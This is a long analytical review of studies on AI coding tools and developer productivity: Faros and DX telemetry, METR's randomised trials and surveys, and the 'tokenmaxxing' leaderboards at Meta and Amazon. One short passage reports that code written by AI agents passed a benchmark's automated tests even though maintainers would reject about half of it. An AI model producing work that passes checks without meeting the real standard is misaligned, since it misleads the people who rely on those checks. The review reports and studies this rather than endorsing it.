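#### Comparing 2025 with 2026

Faros notes that its two reports cover different sets of companies and can't show precise trends from year to year, but it sometimes treats differences between them as trends. It calls the change in bugs per developer, from +9% to +54%, "a concerning acceleration", and suggests that the gain in merged pull requests fell from 98% to 16% because poor code had created a backlog in review. A simpler explanation is that by 2024 or 2025 many teams were already using AI in their lowest-use quarters, which leaves less of a difference to measure.

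Faros has also changed how it interprets similar results. In 2025, developers on high-adoption teams touched 47% more pull requests a day, and Faros's *Lab vs. Reality* presented this as a benefit because AI was helping people handle several pieces of work at once. In 2026 the increase was 67%, and Faros listed it under "thrashing and cognitive load". Either interpretation could be right, and we can't tell which from the number of pull requests touched.

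The most encouraging result in the 2026 report is a 66% rise in completed epics, which are large features that take a team several weeks or more. Faros considers this the finding most closely tied to business results, and finished features are closer to what customers want than merged code. But tasks per developer rose by only 34%, so unless the mix of work changed, each epic contained about a fifth fewer tasks than before. Teams may have finished more features, or they may have divided their work into smaller epics.

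Faros could also follow code into production for about a tenth of the data. In that subset, deployments fell by about 11% and the time from commit to release rose almost sixfold. Faros advises caution with the second figure because it varies so much between organisations.

These problems may already be easing. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) presents data from 22 million automated test and build runs in August 2026. It was published in the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells the service that runs them. The success rate on teams' main code branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken branches sooner. But most teams still weren't shipping faster. Activity on unfinished branches had grown by 40% since the first quarter, so apparently much of the extra work was still unfinished.

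#### Faros's numbers are not DORA's

The 21% and 98% figures come from telemetry that Faros published in July 2025, two months before DORA released its survey, but people often credit them to DORA. *R0007/2026-03-19/C015* (2026), an online fact-check of a claim that attributed both figures to DORA's 2025 report, traces them to Faros. The confusion probably comes in part from Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which discusses both sets of results side by side.

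The incidents figure has also been misattributed. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post, presents the 242% as a finding of DORA's 2026 guide to return on investment, but Faros calculated it from its own customers' data.

The difference matters because the two organisations use different methods and disagree on an important point. DORA argues from its survey that good engineering practices help protect a company from AI's downsides, while Faros reports that quality fell just as much at companies with strong practices. A reader who attributes all these numbers to DORA would miss the disagreement and might think an independent survey had confirmed Faros's telemetry.

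### DX's 2026 benchmarks

DX, which also sells software for measuring engineering teams, published *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), which covers more than 500 of its client companies up to the end of June. The report combines data from the companies' tools with surveys of their developers. DX warns that companies willing to pay for such measurement may not be typical.

Pull requests per engineer rose by about 25%. An earlier DX study, from November 2024 to February 2026, found a rise of about 10%. Justin Reock, DX's deputy technology chief, points out that this is far below the twofold to tenfold gains people in the industry talk about. He also warns that some companies reward engineers for merging more pull requests, which could inflate the figure.

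| Source | What it compares | Pull requests per developer | Pull request size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Random access to Copilot, 2022–23 | +26% | Not given |
| Faros, 2025 | Each team's lowest-use and highest-use quarters | +98% | +154% |
| Faros, 2026 | Each team's lowest-use and highest-use quarters | +16% | +51% |
| He and colleagues | One company over 28 months | +109% | +74% |
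| DX, 2026 | Client companies over time | About +25% | +71% |

The 25% from DX is close to the 26% from the Copilot trials by coincidence and does not confirm it. The trials estimated the effect of a simple tool on the people who used it. DX measured how much output changed while nearly everyone was adopting much stronger tools, and it no longer has enough non-users for a comparison group.

Pull requests got larger wherever the table gives a size, so there is little sign that developers are splitting their work to raise the count. At DX's clients, the average pull request grew from 42 lines to 72 and the number rose 25%, so each engineer was merging roughly twice as much code. By mid-2026, AI had written 52.7% of that code, up from 24% at the end of 2025.

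DX found no general rise in failed changes, though. The failure rate rose by as much as three percentage points at some companies and fell at others. DX treats 4% as the industry norm, so three points would be a very large increase. These mixed results make it hard to accept Faros's claim that quality is falling at every kind of company. They fit better with DORA's view that AI amplifies a company's existing strengths and weaknesses, although they would also fit many other explanations.

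DX is most sceptical about AI's effect on innovation. Quarterly spending on AI at the median technology company rose about 28-fold in a year, to roughly $45,000. Over the same period, the share of engineers' time spent on new features rather than maintenance (the "innovation ratio") rose by only about one percentage point. Reock says this certainly doesn't confirm that AI is helping companies ship more new work.

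But the innovation ratio can't really test that. Suppose engineers spend 60% of their time on new features and 40% on maintenance, and AI makes them 25% faster at both. They will ship 25% more features while the ratio stays at 60%. The ratio would rise only if AI sped up maintenance more than new work, or if managers decided to spend the saved time on features. The flat ratio therefore isn't evidence that nothing was gained, though it is a reason to ask where the time went.

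Faros and DX both benefit commercially when companies believe that AI has large effects, whether good or bad, that are hard to see without better data. Both companies' reports make this case. If a company can't answer Faros's questions about its own engineering, Faros says that this "visibility gap" is the first problem to solve, and it sells a product to solve it. The two companies' data are still valuable because few other organisations can observe thousands of teams. But customers can't check the calculations, and outsiders can't find out why two figures in the same report are inconsistent, as with Faros's incident figures.

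DX has also published a case in which one organisation made a serious effort to cancel unnecessary meetings. Houck says this raised pull requests about twice as much as AI had. If the organisation had made both changes in the same quarter, anyone measuring AI's effect with a before-and-after count would have put it at about three times its real size.

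## METR's trials with open-source developers

METR, a non-profit research institute that tests the abilities of AI systems, avoided the problems with pull request counts by timing tasks that developers had described before anyone knew whether they could use AI on them. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced developers took longer with AI. In its second, which began that August, developers seemed to take less time with AI, but so many people avoided working without it that METR doesn't trust the result.

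### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they would have done anyway. Each task went through the same steps:

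1. The developer described it. In one case, a tool for splitting text into sentences treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as sentences of their own.
2. The developer forecast how long it would take, which in this case was an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. Here the answer was no.
4. The developer wrote the fix, submitted a pull request and made any corrections that a reviewer asked for.
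5. The developer reported the time spent before and after review, which came to 24 minutes and none.

When a coin flip assigned a task to the AI-allowed group, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI prohibited. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

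The raw averages differed by more than that, 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the coin allowed it and 0 if not. For two tasks with the same forecast, *b* is the average difference that AI makes. Using logarithms turns that difference into a percentage, so that one very long task can't swamp the rest. A 19% increase corresponds to a *b* of about 0.174, because e^0.174 is about 1.19.

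### Why METR randomised tasks

In the example of Ana and Ben, Ana's talent and the faster tests made it hard to tell what her AI assistant had added. Suppose we flip a coin before each task to decide whether Ana may use the assistant. She does both groups of tasks herself, on the same code with the same tests, so her talent and the faster tests speed up both. Over enough tasks, only the assistant can make one group systematically quicker.

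The Copilot trials randomised people or teams, so differences between people made the results noisier, and many of those invited never used the tool. METR had less trouble with take-up. In the screen recordings it checked, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed and on 3 of 54 where it was not. Skipping AI when it was allowed and using it when it was not both dilute the estimate a little. Dividing the 19% increase in completion time by the difference in use, as Cui and colleagues did for Copilot, gives an increase of about 24% for the tasks on which developers used AI.

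Describing the tasks in advance matters as much as assigning them at random. Because METR times the whole task, a developer can't improve her result by splitting a fix into several pull requests or adding unnecessary code.

Random assignment can show AI's average effect across many tasks, but not its effect on a single task. Domenic Denicola, a participant who works on Google's Chrome browser, finished one fix without AI in 6 minutes when he had expected 20, while another job took him 90 minutes when he had expected 60. He preferred to trust the statistics for the whole trial rather than guess how each task would have gone under the other condition.

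### Objections to the slowdown

Many people first thought that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and Denicola had little experience with its agent mode. Becker and colleagues replied that developers who had used Cursor were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and that nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours. The one developer with more than 50 hours was roughly 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the others needed more practice. But a second developer then told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including them brings the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

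Developers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI. Some told METR that they added things they would otherwise have skipped. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Kwa (2026), who uses the trial to adjust Anthropic's code counts, estimates that the code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long. Developers who reported doing extra work were slowed down less than the others, whereas we would expect extra work to slow them down more. But they were judging their own behaviour, and longer code may just be wordier, so the question remains partly open.

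METR has better answers to doubts about the timing. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recording and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. Developers failed to finish a few tasks they had committed to, but those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI.

Hourly pay is a more obvious potential flaw because developers earned more by working slowly, but it applied to tasks with and without AI, so it could create a slowdown only if they dawdled more when they had AI. They may have done so a little, since it is easy to turn to social media while waiting for an answer, and one developer admitted to spending that time on Twitter. But waiting took up only about 4% of the time on tasks with AI.

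The number of developers is a more serious limitation. The published interval starts at +2%, so even a small widening could make it include zero, and it did widen somewhat when METR accounted for the chance that it might have recruited different people. The trial therefore gives strong evidence against the 40% time saving that many people expected, but much weaker evidence that AI slowed down developers of this kind in general.

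Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to other settings. They thought five things had contributed to the slowdown: the developers expected too much of AI, knew their projects very well and worked on large codebases, while the AI was unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. These factors would have slowed a newcomer to a small project less. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem before undoing everything and starting again by hand.

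The tools have also changed a great deal. A participant who works on the code of the web forum LessWrong wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that models had already become strikingly more capable since February 2025, when that participant did the study tasks. The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, so it doesn't show that today's agents slow people down.

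### Felt and measured speed

The more lasting result is that the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Before the tasks, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, not the 48 minutes their later estimate implied. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

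The developers were reasonably good at judging how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual completion times, whether or not they could use AI. They had years of practice at telling long tasks from short ones, but they had never done the same task both with and without AI. Atlassian's respondents had the same difficulty when they estimated the hours they had saved.

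Screen recordings may help explain why the work felt faster. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. It's reasonable to prefer easier work that takes somewhat longer, but when a manager asks whether the tool saves time, developers may answer based on how tiring the work was.

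METR puts the overestimate at about 40 percentage points, and knows of no other study that compared surveyed and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. The figure therefore comes from only 16 developers, using tools that are now nearly two years old, so subtracting 40 points from a 2026 survey result to get the true gain would be a mistake. The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, even after dozens of hours of using it.

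### The late-2025 trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the earlier trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (stores of project code). METR again chose at random whether they could use AI on each task.

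| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
| Speed with AI, if speed without it is 1 | 0.84 | 1.22 | 1.04 |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. METR's wording is easy to misread because it reports "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the returning developers as "essentially unchanged", although it changed from 19% more time to 18% less.

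In *METR's developer productivity research*, the blogger Rob Bowley (2026) warned about posts that presented the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both groups' late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The posts also converted the figure wrongly, since someone who needs 18% less time per task can do 22% more tasks in the same time.

The new developers' smaller gain is a little surprising, because some of their projects were smaller and younger, and the early-2025 findings suggested that AI would help more on such projects. The intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the gap, but the gap could also reflect which people and tasks were missing from each group.

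### Why METR doesn't trust the result

By late 2025, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and fewer of them would agree to do half their work without AI. After the first trial, one developer had already said they probably wouldn't take part again for that reason. METR (2026) had trouble recruiting and keeping developers, and thinks it mostly lost the ones who expected the most from AI.

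The developers who took part could choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours without it.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. If a developer is assigned by coin flip to do that 20-hour task without AI, the 18 extra hours earn $900 instead of the $2,700 they would have earned at the old rate. METR believes that rising expectations of AI put more people off than the pay cut did, but it cut the pay while the tools were improving, so the two effects are hard to separate.

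Because all of this happened before the coin toss, the comparison is still fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but those tasks no longer represent their work. Problems after the toss could make the comparison itself unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is, and the gain from AI smaller.

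Agents also made time hard to record because developers often did something unrelated while an agent worked. Developers who count the whole wait will report too much time, and those who guess how long they spent supervising may report too little. Developers said the quality of the finished work also differed between tasks with and without AI. Extra tests and documentation in the AI tasks would mean AI helped more than the recorded times suggest, while worse code would mean it helped less.

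METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. That seems right for the missing people and tasks, but less certain for the timing and quality problems, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

### Selection that grows with the tool's usefulness

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her four hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to half an hour each and saves her only 12 minutes on each of the other six.

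| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that suit AI | 4 | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Other tasks | 6 | 24 | 22.8 | −5% |
| All her work | 10 | 40 | 24.8 | −38% |

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. She is unwilling to do four of them without AI, so she submits only the other six to the trial. The trial measures a 5% time saving on those six, but AI saves her 38% across all ten.

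A better model then comes out, and two more of her tasks shrink to half an hour. All her work now takes 18.2 hours with AI, a saving of about 55%. But she now withholds six tasks, and on the four she submits, AI still saves 5%. A company that ran this trial every year would conclude that AI had stopped improving, even though the tool had become much more useful to her.

The example describes one person, though, and METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If 40% of the participants behaved like her and the rest submitted all ten tasks, the trial would measure a saving of about 29%. If the true saving were 38%, withholding on that scale could not by itself explain METR's results, especially the 4% for new developers. The bias would have to come largely from the people who refused to take part, and METR has no task times for them.

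An independent reanalysis of METR's public data used results from the developers who stayed to gauge the effect of missing developers and tasks. The estimated average time saving across the whole sample was 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer whom AI helped most saved an estimated 25%. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and they resembled the ones AI helped most, the average saving would rise to 20%.

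These differences fit METR's explanation, since AI helped more on the kind of task that people said they withheld. But the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no margins of error. The 20% also can't correct for the missing tasks. If nobody submits the tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, the data contain no examples from which to estimate AI's effect on them.

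### Alternatives to the trial

METR listed six other ways to study the question. Each would ease some of these problems at a cost.

| Design | What it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people would follow the rules | Volunteers cost more as AI improves, and short trials leave out long projects |
| Records of normal AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | People use AI where they expect it to help |
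| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover any kind of work | People have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI |
| One fixed task for everyone | Developers can't withhold tasks | The task may not resemble their job |
| Tests of agents working alone | No need for people to work without AI | They measure what AI can do, which may differ from how much it helps people |
| Assigning each person to AI or no AI for all tasks | Less choosing between tasks | More people would refuse, and gains would be harder to detect |

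Testing agents alone has a practical weakness. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its index of research notes, summarises a study of code that AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark. The code passed the benchmark's automated tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. METR has also tried three of the other ideas.

#### Transcripts

For METR, Amy Deng (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. Deng divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The time saving ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

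Deng treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff became. The AI model usually gave longer time estimates than people did, and the transcripts leave out work people do without AI. People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests, the equivalent of three and a half would not have existed without AI.

The person with the biggest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This matters for METR's trials because a trial that times tasks one after another would miss much of what such a person gains.

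The research group Epoch AI has applied Deng's method to public pull requests for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's merged code would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI. Some of those days may include work that had built up earlier and was merged all at once.

#### Old tasks and new tasks

Even with perfect timing, the measured uplift depends on which tasks a researcher times. Suppose a developer used to spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The old day's work now takes five hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/5, or 1.6. If she keeps coding for four hours a day, her new day's work would once have taken 20 hours, 16 for coding and four for meetings, so the uplift on new tasks is 20/8, or 2.5.

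METR (2026) argues that the increase in the value of her work should lie between the two. She could always keep doing her old tasks, so she gains at least 1.6-fold. But some of the extra coding went undone before because it wasn't worth the time, so counting it at full value overstates the gain. METR thinks its trials measured something in between, since developers chose the tasks when they already had AI and knew what it could do.

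#### A survey about value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3-fold. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers for value ranged from 1.4-fold to 2-fold. The gap between speed and value is consistent with people using AI partly for low-value work.

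Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR's earlier trial, which was under way in March 2025, found a slowdown. The two results could both be right, since the survey covers different people and many other kinds of work, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about the later figures as well.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their estimates more accurate. But they may instead have overcorrected, or have jobs where AI helps less. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

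The sample is also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who use AI the most may have been the most interested in a survey about it. METR still recommends that AI companies run surveys like this one, because they are cheap and can be done internally. It advises them to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers instead of employees. Managers may be less influenced by how the work feels, but like employees, they can't observe how it would have gone without AI.

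#### A fixed task with two models

The newest trial avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave everyone eight hours to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes, or further trains, an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

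This solves the problem of withheld tasks, and people have much less reason to refuse if they get a good model either way. It is also closer to the work of an AI lab than fixing bugs in open-source projects. But a script's running time is easy to measure and to improve by trial and error, which suits AI agents, and much research has no comparable measure. The eight hours cover only the time people actively worked, so the 1.8 figure doesn't measure how much sooner a project would finish if agents or computers ran for long stretches in between.

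The pilot also compares one model with another, rather than with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast at this task. But METR has not measured that first speedup, and to do so it would have to find people willing to work for eight hours without AI.

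## AI usage leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

Some large technology companies were trying to get their developers to use more AI. At Meta and Amazon, employees built leaderboards that ranked their colleagues by AI use, and some people gave AI agents pointless work to raise their scores. This practice, known as "tokenmaxxing", is a clear recent example of Goodhart's law in software engineering.

### What a token count measures

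A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, so a request of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). AI providers usually charge companies by the token, so the counts already exist and cost nothing to collect.

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they reread much of their earlier work at every step. Suppose two engineers at the online shop ask an agent to fix the same postcode fault. One names the file that contains the bad rule, and the agent finishes in 10 steps of 20,000 tokens each, or 200,000 in total. The other asks it to "fix the checkout", and it searches the code for 100 steps of 100,000 tokens each, or 10 million in total. The second engineer scores 50 times as high for the same fix. Unlike a line count, which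 at least measures code that the company ends up with, a token count also rises when the agent does unnecessary work.

### Meta's Claudeonomics

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked more than 85,000 staff, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Munis reports that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion, or roughly 108,000 per second, so nobody could have read more than a tiny fraction of them. Munis estimates that this person could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, though the actual cost depends on how much of the text was new, since providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

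The leaderboard went offline in April 2026, two days after the news site The Information revealed it. A notice on the page said it was taken down because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee had taken it down voluntarily, without being asked by the company.

Meta never told employees to climb the leaderboard. But in 2025 its head of personnel told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January the company changed its performance reviews to offer top performers bonuses of 200% or more. Because impact is hard to demonstrate and token use was counted and ranked, an employee who wanted to look good on AI could easily conclude that using more tokens was the safest choice.

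Managers then spent months undoing that impression. In an April memo quoted in The State of AI's *Meta caps employee AI usage*, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it, and that token use alone does not measure impact. In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that it would cap their usage, according to 卜's Chinese article *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了！*, which draws on The Information's reporting. The memo put the cost of internal AI use in 2026 in the billions of dollars and described a dashboard that would track spending in real time, with token budgets to follow in 2027.

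In September, Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts or adoption dashboards to evaluate their impact. A spokesperson told WIRED that this had always been the case and that Meta judged people on their contributions. That may be true of the formal rules, but staff probably did not believe it, since Meta saw a need to tell them.

### Amazon's Kirorank

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Its retail division also wanted 80% of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" ways of working, and about 60% had done so by February 2026. The retail target comes from an internal document that Business Insider obtained and that People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* summarises. The document warned managers about Goodhart's law by name, and also told them to "set clear adoption and engagement targets".

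In May the Financial Times reported that some employees were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to run up tokens on unnecessary tasks. Later that month Amazon shut down Kirorank, a leaderboard that scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. Amazon's account of these events differs from that of employees who spoke anonymously:

| Question | Amazon and its executives | Unnamed employees |
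|---|---|---|
| Who created Kirorank? | A group of employees, without formal approval | No conflicting account |
| Did people inflate their scores? | Yes, according to a senior vice-president's reported remarks to staff | Yes, and some admit doing it themselves |
| Why did it close? | It had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI | They suspect that it was easy to cheat and wasted money |
| Do token counts affect performance reviews? | No | Managers look at them anyway |

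Business Insider's *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed Amazon had retired the leaderboard and said the company tracks tokens to measure costs. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell reportedly said that the leaderboard's creators had good intentions but that the inflated scores had cost the company money, remarks that heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* relays from the Financial Times. 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated* reports the official explanation that the leaderboard had done its job, along with employees' confessions to cheating. One employee had started cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

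The evidence that people gamed Kirorank is strong, because an executive and people who did it both say it happened. The claim about managers is weaker, because it rests on an employee quoted in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, who said that "managers are looking at it". But people only had to believe this for it to change their behaviour. Neither company has said how many employees inflated their use or what share of tokens was wasted, so it would be a mistake to assume that most of the usage was fake.

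### How usage stopped being a good sign

Before leaderboards ranked employees by token use, token counts were a poor measure of productivity but a reasonable sign of adoption. Employees had little reason to use tokens except to get something done, so someone who used 50 million a month had probably made AI part of their work, unlike someone who used none.

The leaderboards gave employees a reason to use tokens even when their work didn't require them. Suppose Ana uses 50 million tokens a month on real work and Ben uses 10 million. Ben worries about his next review, so he sets an agent to summarise old documents every night, and his monthly total rises to 200 million. He now ranks far above Ana, although nobody reads the summaries. Someone who wasn't worried about a review could do the same just because they enjoy winning.

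Ben can meet a weekly-use target by asking one trivial question a week, which costs almost nothing. This makes the adoption rate less informative, but the rate can't go above 100%. A leaderboard has no ceiling, so anyone who wants to stay on top has to use AI more than everyone else competing. This is why Amazon and Meta came to worry about computing bills as well as bad data.

### The case for encouraging use

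Executives had a sensible reason to push employees to use AI. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, said that most people won't try something new without an incentive, though he disliked the one Amazon had created. Microsoft's Copilot trial supports his first point, since few of the invited developers signed up until the company sent reminders. But those reminders were ordinary emails, so companies can get many more people to try a tool without ranking anyone.

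Bosworth defended heavy use more strongly, saying that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". He added, "this is easy money". If the tokens double what the engineer costs, Meta comes out ahead once his output more than doubles. At the low end of Bosworth's estimate, a fivefold increase, Meta would get 2.5 times as much work per dollar.

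However, Bosworth didn't explain how he measured the gain or what he was comparing it with. Meta's best engineer was presumably very productive before he had AI. If he already produced three times as much as a typical colleague, and Bosworth meant that he now produces five times as much, AI increased his output by a factor of about 1.7, and Meta would be getting less output per dollar than before. Even if the whole gain came from AI, we could infer little from it about how much an average engineer would gain from the same budget, and even less about one trying to climb a leaderboard.

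Encouragement also came from people who benefit when companies use more AI. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process the tokens. Munis quotes him as saying he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Huang didn't explain why half a salary was the right amount.

### Can people game normalized deployments?

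Amazon replaced raw token counts with a metric called normalized deployments. It doesn't appear to have published a formula, and descriptions of the metric differ. According to heise, it tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. *When the Agent Games Your Metric* (Seven, 2026) describes it as a test of whether AI-generated code is useful and ships. An engineer who ships one small AI-written fix every week would score very well on regularity but badly on how much useful code AI produces.

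Either version should be harder to game than a token count, because employees can waste tokens without paying for them or getting anyone's approval. A needless deployment normally has to pass tests and review, and it might break something for customers, which the engineer would then have to explain.

Engineers can still inflate these measures. An engineer can ask an agent to make a one-line correction she would otherwise have typed herself, so that it counts as AI-written, or have it divide one change into five. Before Kirorank closed, Amazon's retail division already expected most teams to triple their software release speed and at least 25 teams to raise output tenfold. *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (Drecksler, 2026) lists weekly deployments per engineer among the numbers the division was tracking. These goals give teams a reason to make each release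 smaller.

An older Amazon metric shows how this could mislead the company. In AWS's *Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience*, Jim Haughwout, an Amazon vice-president, describes dividing the cost of making software by the number of units delivered, which for many teams means deployments. Suppose a team costs $100,000 a week and deploys 50 times, so each deployment costs $2,000. If the team splits every deployment in two, the cost per deployment falls to $1,000 and the company appears to have halved its costs, although it still spends $100,000 a week.

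Haughwout's safeguard is to pair the cost with "tension metrics", which should reveal any damage to security or reliability. That works only if the second metric doesn't share the first one's weakness. Among other improvements, he reports a 32.5% fall in incident-related tickets per deployment since 2022. Splitting the same work into more deployments would also lower that rate, just as trivial deployments lower DORA's change fail rate, so tickets per week would be a better check.

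### What usage data can still show

*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), published on 27 October 2026, tells Amazon's engineers that long-term outcomes are the best measure of their work. Terkowitz calls token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures, and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex. He also says that engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current AI tools should document why, and that this is not a failing.

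Amazon still considers the metrics useful, however. Terkowitz writes that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and that engineers may use them with care when thinking about their careers. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, points out that the memo leaves open whether the metrics play any part in formal reviews or promotions. Engineers who are worried about this could still decide to keep their token counts up.

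The correlation may well be real, but Amazon published no figures for it, and it would not show that AI caused the extra output. The Amazon teams that used AI most may already have been its best teams. At the company with the doubling target, early adopters were far ahead of their colleagues before they had AI tools.

Terkowitz's advice to managers is more useful. He suggests looking at teams at the 10th percentile of AI use to find out why they use it so little, and at teams at the 90th to check whether their output has grown to match. Managers can use the usage figures to choose which teams to look into, but they need other evidence to explain low use or measure output.

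Low counts are also easier to interpret than high ones. An engineer whose logs show no tokens for three months almost certainly hasn't been using the company's tools, but one with a billion tokens may have rebuilt the payment system or left an agent running over the weekend. The date each person started using a tool is also valuable, because difference-in-differences studies depend on it. Companies can use low counts and start dates without ranking engineers.

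Even a chart of total tokens is now hard to interpret. Uber used up its 2026 budget for Claude Code by April, and its chief operating officer said that the gains had not kept pace with the spending. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that AT&T has begun limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot. Under a cap, engineers may switch to cheaper models, write clearer instructions or stop running agents they didn't need, so tokens can fall while productivity stays the same or rises. But tokens can also fall because engineers give up work that AI was helping with.

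## Anthropic's figures on code and research output

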